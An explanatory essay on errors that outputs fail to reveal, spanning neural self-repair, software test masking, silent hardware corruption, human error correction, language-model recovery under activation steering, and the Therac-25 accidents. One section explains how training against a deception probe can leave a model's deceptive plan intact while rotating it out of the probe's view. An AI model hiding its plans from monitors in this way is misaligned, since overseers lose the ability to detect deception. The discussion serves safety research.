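A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 when the signal is intact and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The unit was already opposing the signal, and removing the signal exposed the rest of its contribution, so a comparison of only these two cases makes it look as if the unit began compensating after the damage. Of 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A backup unit that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend in the line. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. If this account is right, compensation doesn't depend on any part of the network detecting an error.

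It has been tested mainly on a single true-or-false token, and other work suggests the results are more mixed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads one by one from a small model, Pythia-410M. Some later heads had been suppressing the removed heads' signal. This suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal, which is consistent with a fixed opposition that can be released only once. Backup heads also contributed more as heads were removed. They did not do this when the experimenters cut only the direct link from the removed heads to the backups, so their response must depend at least partly on a less direct route.

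Self-repair has been found in GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama and several other model families, so larger models probably have it too. The percentages are much less likely to apply to them, because they vary even between layers and tokens of the same model. The experimenters broke working parts on purpose, so their results show how much damage a network can absorb but don't indicate how many faults it contains.

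### How often tests miss an erroneous state

In ordinary software, measured rates of masking run from zero to nearly 100%. Jahangirova and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that developers had found and fixed in six Java projects. They ran the faulty and corrected versions of the code side by side and compared the values of the variables during each run. They found no masking in 258,372 runs at *unit level*, where a test calls one method (a named block of code) and checks the result. The method produced a visibly wrong result in 54% of the runs, and in the others the data never went wrong.

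A *system-level* test runs the whole program and checks only the final output. The researchers ran such tests on the Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript files, and found masking in 60 of 528 runs, or 11.4%. All 60 came from 4 of the 22 bugs that the inputs had triggered, and 41 came from a single bug, so a different set of bugs could easily have given a very different figure.

In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) found far more masking in the same collection. They inserted a hand-written check next to each bug and ran the developers' own tests. Of the tests that called a faulty method, 30% produced an erroneous state and still passed.

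These percentages also count runs in which the data never went wrong, so there was nothing to mask. Counting only runs with an erroneous state makes the contrast sharper:

| Study | Faults | Where the result was checked | Runs with an erroneous state | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahangirova and colleagues | Real | On leaving the faulty method | 139,010 | 0% |
| Jahangirova and colleagues | Artificial | On leaving the faulty method | 483,097 | 6.9% |
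| Jahangirova and colleagues | Real, one program | In the final output file | 484 | 12.4% |
| Abou Assi and colleagues | Real | By the developers' tests | 36,396 | 97.4% |

Much of the difference comes from where in the program the values are checked. Abou Assi and colleagues traced nine faulty versions of two other Java programs and found that the wrong values always disappeared after the faulty method had finished, so a unit-level test would have caught them when the method returned. In Defects4J, the paths from fault to output also tended to be longer in masked runs than in failing ones, with more remainders, divisions and other operations that can lose information.

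The choice of tests also matters. Jahangirova and colleagues generated new tests aimed at the faulty lines, whereas most of the developers' tests existed before anyone knew of the bug. A bug that made many of those existing tests fail would probably have been fixed at once, so the bugs that survive are the ones those tests miss. A developer's test may also pass because it doesn't check the part of the output that is wrong, so some of the 97% are probably visible failures that nobody checked for.

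Artificial faults behave differently from real ones. In about 35% of the methods with real bugs, the fix changed a return statement or added an early exit, so no later step in the method could mask the fault. A fault planted in the middle of a calculation has more steps after it that can mask it.

Jahangirova and colleagues also list earlier studies with rates from 7.4% to 78%, but the lowest and highest rates are defined differently. The 7.4% rate comes from 19 planted faults and counts all coincidental correctness, including cases where no erroneous state arose. The 78% rate comes from 12 real faults in one C program of about 1,000 lines and counts only masked erroneous states.

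Even within one study, the average rate of masking is a poor predictor of the rate for any particular fault. Abou Assi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Masri and colleagues of 148 faulty versions of ten programs, in which 15.7% of all tests had a masked erroneous state. The share was zero for 41 of the versions and 99.3% for another.

None of these rates covers faults that never affect the output. Defects4J contains only bugs that somebody noticed, and Jahangirova and colleagues kept only artificial faults that changed the output in at least one test, which excluded 745 of 1,870 (40%). Some of the excluded faults would have changed the output on an untested input and others would never have changed it, but the study doesn't separate the two.

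These percentages don't apply to language models, whose faults don't come from a programmer mistyping a line. The effect of distance between a fault and the check is more likely to carry over, because each step in between is another chance for the erroneous state to vanish. In this respect, a test that judges an AI agent only by the result of a run with hundreds of steps is much more like the system-level tests than the unit-level ones.

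### Silent hardware corruption in training

Faulty chips sometimes compute a wrong number without signalling an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare defects matter. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite six interruptions from this cause during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures come from large-scale training, so they need no extrapolation from small models. But they include only corruption that somebody noticed, and they depend on the number and quality of the chips.

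Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, fixing the order of every calculation so that any difference had to come from the hardware. During training from scratch, the *loss* (the model's prediction error, which engineers use to monitor training) was nearly identical on all machines, but the weights drifted steadily apart. On one machine, nothing differed for 450 steps, and then the weights began to diverge quickly.

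The errors were small. In a separate experiment that reset the weights after every step, the error in the gradient, which determines how the weights change, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. Machines with very different amounts of corruption also drifted at similar speeds. Ma and colleagues infer that corruption only triggers the drift and the training process then amplifies it.

Weights can drift without making a model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several question-answering tasks. On one task, the model from the healthy machine got 90.8% right, and most models from faulty machines scored within a point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy model's on at most about 6% of questions, while shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7% of answers. By this measure, the corrupted models differ from the healthy one no more than an ordinary rerun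 would, and only comparison with the paired healthy run shows that anything went wrong. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every question wrong. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, which left time for training to recover.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults by flipping bits in the matrix multiplications of small models during training. The weights changed in every run, but for most bit positions the loss stayed close to normal. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably raised the loss. Faults in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, mostly had temporary effects, while those in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did lasting damage.

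How often the faults occurred made a large difference. For one type of fault in a model with 60 million parameters, the loss after 1,000 steps was:

| Faults injected | Loss (4.30 without faults) |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 step in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 step in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 4.30 |

At the lowest rate, the loss no longer showed that anything was wrong. All these rates are far higher than those in real training. Altenbernd and colleagues intended them as stress tests, so the losses in the table don't predict the damage to a large model.

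A common safeguard can also hide corruption. *Gradient clipping* shrinks any gradient larger than a set threshold by multiplying it by the threshold divided by the gradient's size. If a fault makes the size infinite, the multiplier becomes zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch, but training continues. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this on a single chip. They warn that in a large run, where many chips pool their gradients, one faulty chip could erase every other chip's contribution to that step.

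Checks inside the training process catch many but not all of these faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% of the faults injected into a Llama model with about a billion parameters and 63% of those injected into a smaller Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps. When a fault corrupted only ten values, the detection rate was 43% for the Llama model and 41% for the Qwen model.

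Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeated any suspicious step. This brought the loss back to its fault-free level in all three model sizes they tried and slowed training by about 1%. Repeating a step works without knowing the correct weights, because the same data and starting weights should give the same result twice.

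## How does internal feedback differ from a score on outcomes?

Altenbernd and colleagues repeated suspicious training steps, which is a simple use of internal feedback. The error signal, a weight update of unusual size, arises inside the training process, which uses it to correct itself before the damage spreads. A benchmark score for the finished model is external feedback, because someone outside the process judges the results.

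### Who receives the signal, and when

| Signal | Who or what receives it | When it arrives | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual size of a weight update | The training process | During the training step | A sign that this step went wrong |
| Mark on a final answer | An evaluator, or an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights | After the task | Right or wrong |
| Mark on each written step | An evaluator, or an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights | After the task | Where the first mistake is |
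| Error message from a program the model has just written | The model | During the task | What failed, and often on which line |

The error message has features of both internal feedback and a score. It comes from outside the model, as a score does, but arrives early enough for the model to fix the program before handing it over.

Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, use "internal feedback" more broadly, for any signal in an animal or machine that doesn't flow from the senses towards action. One of their models shows how much such a signal can do. A hand follows a moving object. The distance x between them grows by a factor a at each step unless the controller corrects it, and the sensor signal s reports each distance one step late:

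```
x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)     u: correction to the hand, w: movement of the object
s(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)              v: internal feedback
```

The best controller with internal feedback sets u = −a²·s and v = −a·s. The best one without it has v = 0 and u = −(a²/4)·s. If a is 1.5 and the object makes a single jump of 1, the distance develops like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
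|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With internal feedback | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without | 1 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

Both controllers receive the first report of the jump at step 2, and the one with internal feedback cancels the whole distance at once. The next report would normally still show the distance of 1.5 from step 2, which the controller has already corrected, so v subtracts 1.5. Without that subtraction, the controller keeps reacting to distances it has already corrected, and it does best by responding a quarter as strongly. Once a reaches 2, even this weaker response no longer brings the hand back.

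A test that checks only whether the hand is within 0.1 of the object at step 20 passes both controllers, although one got that close at step 3 and the other only at step 20.

### One failure rate, two unknowns

Suppose an erroneous state that would spoil the output arises in a fraction e of tasks, and the system corrects a fraction c of these states in time. The failure rate is then:

```
f = e × (1 - c)
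```

| System | Errors arise in (e) | Share corrected (c) | Failure rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% of tasks | 0% | 1% |
| B | 10% of tasks | 90% | 1% |
| C | 50% of tasks | 98% | 1% |

On any single task, a score for the final output is the same whether the system made no error or made one and corrected it. Scoring more tasks gives a better estimate of f, but f alone doesn't determine e and c.

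A corrector can therefore decay without anyone noticing. If errors arise in 0.1% of tasks and a perfect corrector stops working, the failure rate rises from 0 to 0.1%, and 1,000 tests still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. A drop in e can also offset the decay. Retraining might lower e from 20% to 2% while c falls from 99% to 90%, which leaves the failure rate at 0.2%. If a new kind of task later pushes e back up to 20%, the retrained system will fail on 2% of tasks, ten times as often as the old one would have.

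An evaluator needs a second measurement to separate e from c, either from inside the system or from a trace the correction leaves in the output.

### Errors that people correct before speaking or moving

Psychologists who study speech face the same two unknowns. Speakers get about 99.9% of their words right, according to estimates cited by Teghipco, Okada and colleagues (2023) in *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production*. Either the brain rarely prepares a wrong word, or it often does and corrects the mistake before the person speaks. Teghipco and colleagues say there is little strong, direct evidence for such correction.

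The classic experiments provoke slips of the tongue. A participant silently reads word pairs such as "dove ball", "deer back" and "dark bone", and must then say "barn door" aloud. The repeated d–b pattern sometimes makes them say "darn bore" instead. Motley, Camden and Baars found in 1982 that participants made fewer slips when the slip would have produced a taboo word, as Nooteboom and Quené (2008) recount in *Self-monitoring and feedback*. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* gives "tool kits" as an example of a risky pair and "tool carts" as a harmless one. The skin's electrical response, a sign of arousal, was also higher on the taboo trials, even when participants made no slip.

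Nooteboom and Quené conclude that the taboo words were present in inner speech before the speakers edited them out. The skin response alone doesn't establish this, because a participant who merely noticed the vulgar possibility while reading might react the same way.

*The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms* (Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 32 German-speaking students, using 152 target pairs of each kind. The students made taboo slips on 0.43% of pairs and neutral slips on 0.91%. If both kinds arise equally often, the students must have stopped at least 53% of the taboo slips, and more if they also stopped some neutral ones. But if taboo slips are rarer to begin with, the share could be much lower. The brain recordings gave only modest support for extra conflict on taboo pairs, with a significant difference at one of six electrodes.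 Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which taboo slips were more common than neutral ones.

Teghipco and colleagues looked for signs of internal correction in brain scans of 34 people who recited tongue twisters silently or in their imagination. They analysed only the recitations that participants reported as correct. A region of the left temporal lobe involved in processing words responded more strongly when the likely slip was a taboo word than when it was an ordinary one. There was no significant difference between twisters likely to cause non-word slips and those likely to cause real-word slips. The taboo result is consistent with internal correction, but participants judged their own accuracy and may have missed some errors.

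Some corrections can be heard in speech. A speaker may begin with "g–" and then say "bad game". Nooteboom and Quené argue that the speaker must have caught this slip in inner speech, because the fragment is shorter than the time a person needs to react to a sound. Their totals from eight published experiments imply that speakers broke off 57% of the sound swaps that would have made non-words, compared with 42% of those that would have made real words. These counts don't include slips that speakers repaired before making any sound.

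Muscle recordings come much closer to counting corrected errors. Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, had 18 people press a button with the left or right thumb depending on the colour of a light, while ignoring whether the light appeared on the left or the right. Each person did 2,304 trials with electrodes over the thumb muscles of both hands. On many correct trials, the wrong thumb's muscle became active first, but too weakly to press the button. Rochet and colleagues call this a *partial error*.

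| | Light on the same side as the correct button | Light on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button pressed | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| Partial error, then correct button | 7.5% | 18.0% |

If each wrong press counts as an error that the person failed to stop, people stopped roughly 70% of wrong muscle activations in both conditions. The button presses alone show only that wrong presses were nearly three times as common when the light was on the opposite side. The muscle recordings show that this happened because errors arose about two and a half times as often, while people corrected them about equally well. The recordings still miss errors that the brain cancels before they reach the muscles.

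A tester who timed responses precisely would also have had a hint of the partial errors. In those that participants didn't notice, the wrong muscle became active 208 milliseconds after the light on average, the right one 127 milliseconds later, and the button closed after another 96. The total, 431 milliseconds, is slower than the overall averages of 359 and 391 for the two conditions. A single slow press is weak evidence of a partial error, though, since people are slow for many reasons.

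After every trial, participants rated how sure they were that they had made a partial error. They reported only about a third of their partial errors, though they rarely reported one that hadn't happened. They noticed partial errors more easily when the burst of muscle activity was larger or the correction was slower. In earlier recordings, partial errors had produced a brain response characteristic of errors, so the nervous system apparently detects many mistakes that the person doesn't notice.

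### A language model that restarts its answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added chosen patterns to language models' activations while the models were writing, a method called *activation steering*, and looked for signs of recovery. They took the patterns from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

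The researchers asked the model 38 how-to questions and, at every token, boosted a feature unrelated to the question. They tuned the strength of the boost so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. The grader, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, also split each reply into attempts wherever the model explicitly said it was starting again.

In one trial, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started over. The score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second, although the second contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

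| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only (4,877 trials) | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 internal features switched off (4,875 trials) | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Prompt asks the model to stop if it goes off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families recovered in less than 1% of trials. The study can't show whether size, design or training explains the gap. The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused the restarts. Steering with patterns taken from Wikipedia article titles instead of from the autoencoder gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.

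McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features by comparing replies matched to their questions with replies shuffled among the questions. Switching off random features with similar activity did not lower the recovery rate, which was then 4.2%. On 20 new questions, switching off features from the set lowered the 5.0% recovery rate by 30% to 45%. The features therefore contribute to recovery, although most recoveries happened without them. They do not simply detect off-topic text, because only about half were more active on such text and switching off either half lowered the rate.

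The team then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on artificial examples of replies that begin off topic, admit the mistake and correct it. The more such examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model had learned to produce the wording of a correction without getting better at correcting. The researchers tried only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training, though doing so might have taught it to resist steering.

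McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether a restart requires any signal from inside the model. They took the off-topic openings of steered replies, 500 to 2,000 characters long, and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own reply, with steering off. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved its answer in about 95% of those. On the same questions under steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and improved its answer in about half of those. Detecting the error therefore depended largely on the text already written, so an outside reader could have detected it too.

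Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers scored three continuations under steering on a separate relevance scale. The continuation scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's correction. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance, or the wording of the correction may be better context than an ordinary on-topic passage.

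The 3.8% covers only recoveries that the model announced in words. It leaves out silent recoveries, including the kind of compensation without detection that McGrath and colleagues found. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second grader that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but its scores were too high. Replies that it rated 8 or more out of 10 got an average of 3.3 from a human. The rate of silent recovery in the smaller models is therefore unknown.

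### Marking the steps as well as the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can mark each step as well as the final answer. Developers can then train the model on the marks for final answers alone (*outcome-based* supervision) or on the marks for individual steps (*process-based* supervision). Both are external feedback, because the marks come from outside the model. Marking the steps covers more of what the model wrote, but it doesn't show what happened in the model's activations.

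In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. For each training method, human raters read 200 solutions with the right final answer and looked for the first major mistake in the reasoning. Some methods also used a *reward model*, a second network that predicts whether a solution is correct, to pick the best of 96 attempts and in some cases to guide the training.

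| Training method | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
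| Imitation, then training guided by a reward model | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training guided by a reward model | Reward model trained on step marks | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last column gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained at least one mistake. With majority voting, the two methods were about equally accurate on final answers, but the model rewarded for correct answers had flawed reasoning behind its correct answers nearly twice as often. The gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

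The predictions of reward models trained only on final answers matched human marks on the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels used in training. Feedback on outcomes can thus train a reward model to assess reasoning, at least on these problems. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to the dataset. Grade-school arithmetic may make it more likely, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer.

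These rates can't be applied to current models, since even the best 2022 model got one in eight grade-school problems wrong. The cases in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) show that newer models still make mistakes while reaching right answers, but they don't show how often this happens.

Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if its content was wrong or if the model would have to undo it to reach the solution. They then counted every later step as incorrect too. Under this rule, a solution in which the model notices and repairs a mistake is as flawed as one in which the mistake stands. The rule matters more today because training on such marks would discourage visible self-correction, which is now common in models trained to reason at length.

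### Can a model correct itself without outside information?

Early researchers on self-correction assumed that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding one. If so, a model could improve an answer simply by criticising and revising it. Several papers in 2023 reported that this worked, and others soon found that it left answers no better or made them worse.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, trace much of the disagreement to experimental design. Some experiments used the correct answers to produce the feedback, which no real user could do. Others started from weak prompts, so the revision only repaired a poor first attempt. The survey, which mainly covers work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that models improve their answers on general tasks when they are given only a prompt to check their own work.

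A short calculation shows why access to the correct answers distorts the result. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and d the share of right answers that it spoils:

```
change in accuracy = (1 - p) × r  -  p × d
```

With p = 70%, r = 20% and d = 10%, revision gains 6 percentage points and loses 7, so accuracy falls to 69%. If the experimenter uses the answer key to revise only the wrong answers, the loss disappears and accuracy rises to 76%. The model's ability to revise is the same in both cases, so the 7-point difference comes from knowing which answers to revise.

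Under this formula, self-correction also becomes harder to demonstrate as models improve. At p = 70%, r must be more than 2.3 times d for revision to help, but at p = 95% it must be more than 19 times d. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy overall even if it only occasionally changes right answers to wrong ones.

Kamoi and colleagues identify three exceptions to the negative findings on self-correction. Prompting alone can be enough when the task splits into parts that are easy to check separately, such as a list of names. Self-correction also works when the model has reliable outside feedback, for example from a program that runs its code. Developers can also train a model to correct itself if they have a lot of training data. In each case the model gets better information about its mistakes or better training in finding them, which fits the survey's conclusion that the bottleneck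 is producing the feedback rather than acting on it.

The steering experiment supports part of this account. Without the disturbance, Llama-3.3-70B usually succeeded once it had restarted, but it restarted in at most 13.5% of cases, even though the preceding text was plainly off topic. An error in a calculation is much harder to spot than a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability. McKenzie and colleagues' training recipe failed, but they used one small model and never trained it under the disturbance, so the failure doesn't contradict the survey's finding on training.

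The negative findings mostly concern older models that researchers only prompted to check their work. They don't show that current models, which developers train at length to solve problems step by step, can't correct themselves. McKenzie and colleagues describe explicit self-correction in such models as well documented. But counting phrases like "wait, that's not right" is a poor way to measure it, because their smaller model learned to restart more often without improving more often.

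### When an internal signal becomes a training score

Developers could also measure an error signal inside a model and use it as a score in training. A *probe*, a small detector that reads activations, might estimate whether a model is planning to deceive its user. The developer then subtracts the probe's reading from the reward:

```
reward = task score - k × probe reading
```

The constant k sets how much the reading counts. The signal is now external feedback, because the training algorithm uses it to change the model's weights.

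Training can lower the probe's reading without removing the plan. Suppose the model represents the plan with strength s along a direction in its activations, and θ is the angle between that direction and the one the probe reads. The reading is then s × cos θ. At first s is 1 and θ is 0°, so the reading is 1. Training can bring the reading to 0 by reducing s to 0, which removes the plan, or by increasing θ to 90°, which leaves the plan at full strength but undetectable by the probe. If the task score is the same in both cases, so is the reward. In the second case the plan resembles the unobservable quantity x2 in the control example, except that training made it unobservable.

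*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of this objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." It also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 description of training with interpretability techniques as "the Most Forbidden Technique". The paper defends the practice but concedes that it deserves its bad reputation.

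*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes a related objection. Critics expect training that uses model internals to be fragile or ineffective, and also to break the tools that auditors need to check whether a model is scheming. A developer would then give up a working test for a small or temporary improvement. Those who oppose even researching the technique add that leading laboratories might adopt it once someone had developed it.

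Training on outcomes alone doesn't discourage faults that leave a model's outputs unchanged, and it can reward deception that the grader fails to notice. The case for training on internal signals is that they might reach such faults. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also distinguishes studying the technique from using it on the most advanced models. Laboratories would have to change highly optimised training systems to adopt it, so publishing research wouldn't automatically lead to its use.

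If the probe's signal could change only what a model aims for, and not how it represents its plans, training would have less opportunity to produce plans that the probe can't detect. Nobody has shown how to reliably separate the parts of a large language model that set its aims from those that represent its plans.

A developer could also keep a second probe out of training and use it only for checks. If the first probe's reading falls while the second's stays high, training has probably hidden the plan instead of removing it. The check fails if both probes read nearly the same direction, because training that hides the plan from one would also hide it from the other.

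## Why would a fault matter if no output shows it?

Many software testers would say it doesn't matter, because they, like Jahangirova and colleagues, count a defect as a fault only if it can cause a wrong output.

The practice of *mutation testing* rests on a similar view. To find out how good a set of tests is, programmers make many small changes to a program and count how many of the changed versions, called mutants, fail a test. But no test can catch some of the mutants. Here is an example in a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

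```
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) return a;     // mutant: if (a >= b) return a;
    else       return b;
}
```

The mutant differs from the original only when a and b are equal, and then it returns a instead of b, which is the same number. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and consider it a nuisance because it makes good tests look worse than they are. If a set of tests catches 80 of 100 mutants and 10 of the other 20 are equivalent, the tests have caught 80 of the 90 mutants that any test could catch, or 89%.

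There is also a good argument for the view, which is that correct programs often differ internally. Two sorting programs can put the same list in order through different intermediate steps, and if every departure from a reference version were a fault, each would be faulty by the standard of the other. The Closure Compiler makes large internal changes to programs by rewriting them and deleting their dead code, and its users want those changes.

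However, two versions are equivalent only under particular conditions. Suppose a programmer adapts the function to compare customer records by age, and the company's rule is that the second record wins a tie. The mutant now returns the wrong customer whenever two ages are equal, although its comparison hasn't changed. Jahangirova and colleagues similarly compare faults whose effects don't reach the output to "nasty unexploded mines", which a slight change in the program's environment can set off.

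Much of the dispute is therefore about how far ahead to look. For someone who judges the program only as it stands, the mutant has no fault, but someone who has to maintain the program for ten years has reason to say it does. In practice, how much the fault matters depends on how likely the conditions are to change and how much harm would follow.

### A broken unit behind a majority vote

One such change is the breakdown of another part. Suppose three units answer yes or no, each errs independently 1% of the time, and the system returns the majority answer. As in the earlier calculation for three copies of a component, the vote is then wrong about 0.03% of the time. If one unit is broken and always wrong, the vote is right only when both of the others are right:

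```
P(vote is wrong) = 1 - 0.99² = 0.0199   (about 2%)
```

With the broken unit, the system fails 67 times as often. It now fails more often than a single working unit, which fails 1% of the time.

Strictly speaking, this fault is not output-neutral, because it changes the answer whenever one of the other units errs. About 150 random tests would have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. But the fault is harder to find when the working units are more reliable. If each errs once in a million answers, a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 1.5 million tests, even though the broken unit makes failures nearly 700,000 times as common as they would be if all three units worked. If the working units never err, the fault is output-neutral until one of them breaks too. An engineer who could read the three votes separately would need only a handful of tests, because the same unit would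 repeatedly disagree with the other two.

*Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) describes this danger in a power-steering controller, slightly altered from a real Thyssenkrupp Components product. The controller has two microcontrollers, each with three redundant sensors. A sensor that shuts down is easy to detect, but one that drifts seems to work while reporting wrong values. The other two sensors outvote a single drifting sensor, but if a second one drifts, the two faulty sensors outvote the one that still works.

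A hidden fault also lasts longer than a visible one, because nobody repairs it. Suppose a machine has two sensors but works equally well with only one, and each sensor has a 1% chance of breaking in any year. If a mechanic checks both every year and replaces a broken one, the machine loses both only if they break in the same year, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening over ten years. Without the checks, each sensor has a 9.6% chance of breaking within ten years, so the chance of losing both is about 0.9%.

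### How a hidden fault can spoil a later test

An undetectable fault can also stop a test from finding a detectable one. Circuit testers usually design their tests on the assumption that a circuit has only one fault, because there are too many combinations of faults to test for each one. In a circuit with 100 wires, each of which may be stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, there are 200 single faults but about 5 × 10^47 combinations.

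Friedman (1967), in *Fault Detection in Redundant Circuits*, showed that tests designed in this way may no longer work if an undetectable fault is already present. A small circuit is enough to see why:

```
F = A or (A and B and C)
```

The second term is redundant, because it can be 1 only when A is 1, and then F is 1 anyway. Two tests are enough to catch any single stuck wire that can change the output. The first sets A, B and C to 1, 0, 1, which should make F 1, and the second sets them to 0, 1, 1, which should make F 0.

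Now suppose B's wire into the AND gate sticks at 1, which doesn't change the output for any input. Later, the wire that carries A directly to the OR gate sticks at 0.

| A, B, C | Correct output | Only B's wire stuck at 1 | Only A's direct wire stuck at 0 | Both stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 (first test) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 (second test) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
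| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the second fault would make the circuit fail the first test. But with B's wire stuck at 1, the redundant term is 1 in that test and replaces the missing signal. The circuit passes both tests and then gives the wrong answer whenever A is 1 and C is 0. Using 1, 0, 0 as the first test would have detected the two faults together, but a tester who assumes that only one wire can be stuck at a time has no reason to prefer that input.

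*Fault Modeling and Simulation*, a set of course notes on circuit testing, says that an undetectable fault can make two other faults look the same, even though a test could otherwise tell them apart. A technician who relies on that test may then replace the wrong part.

Friedman took the result as a reason, besides cost, to remove certain kinds of redundancy from circuits. He made an exception for some redundancy that serves a purpose, such as a term that prevents glitches in a circuit like the multiplexer. With such redundancy, tests designed for one fault at a time may remain valid.

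### The same bug in two radiotherapy machines

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were radiotherapy machines that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson's *Medical Devices* explains that X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does, because the filter that evens out the X-rays absorbs much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the beam was at X-ray strength, the patient received a massive overdose.

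The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the settings were unsafe. Its successor, the Therac-25, relied on software for many of these checks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, also reused some of the Therac-20's software routines.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the bug that both machines shared. An operator would sometimes type "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly change it to "e" for electrons. By then, one part of the program might already have read the "x" and started setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not reread the entry. Another part moved the turntable according to the corrected entry. The beam settings then no longer matched the turntable, and the software apparently had no check for this.

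In 1986, a Therac-25 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, overdosed two patients in this way, and both died. The first should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The centre had already treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years. After the first accident, engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error, so the centre put it back into use. The centre's physicist and the machine's operator worked out only after the second accident that the error depended on how fast the operator edited the entry.

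A Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing and found that certain sequences set off the same bug. On this machine, the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt.

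The bug therefore did leave visible signs on the Therac-20. Checking only the doses that patients received would not have revealed it, but each blown fuse was a sign of a masked error. Operators had seen fuses blow for as long as the centre had owned the machine, and nobody had connected this with the software.

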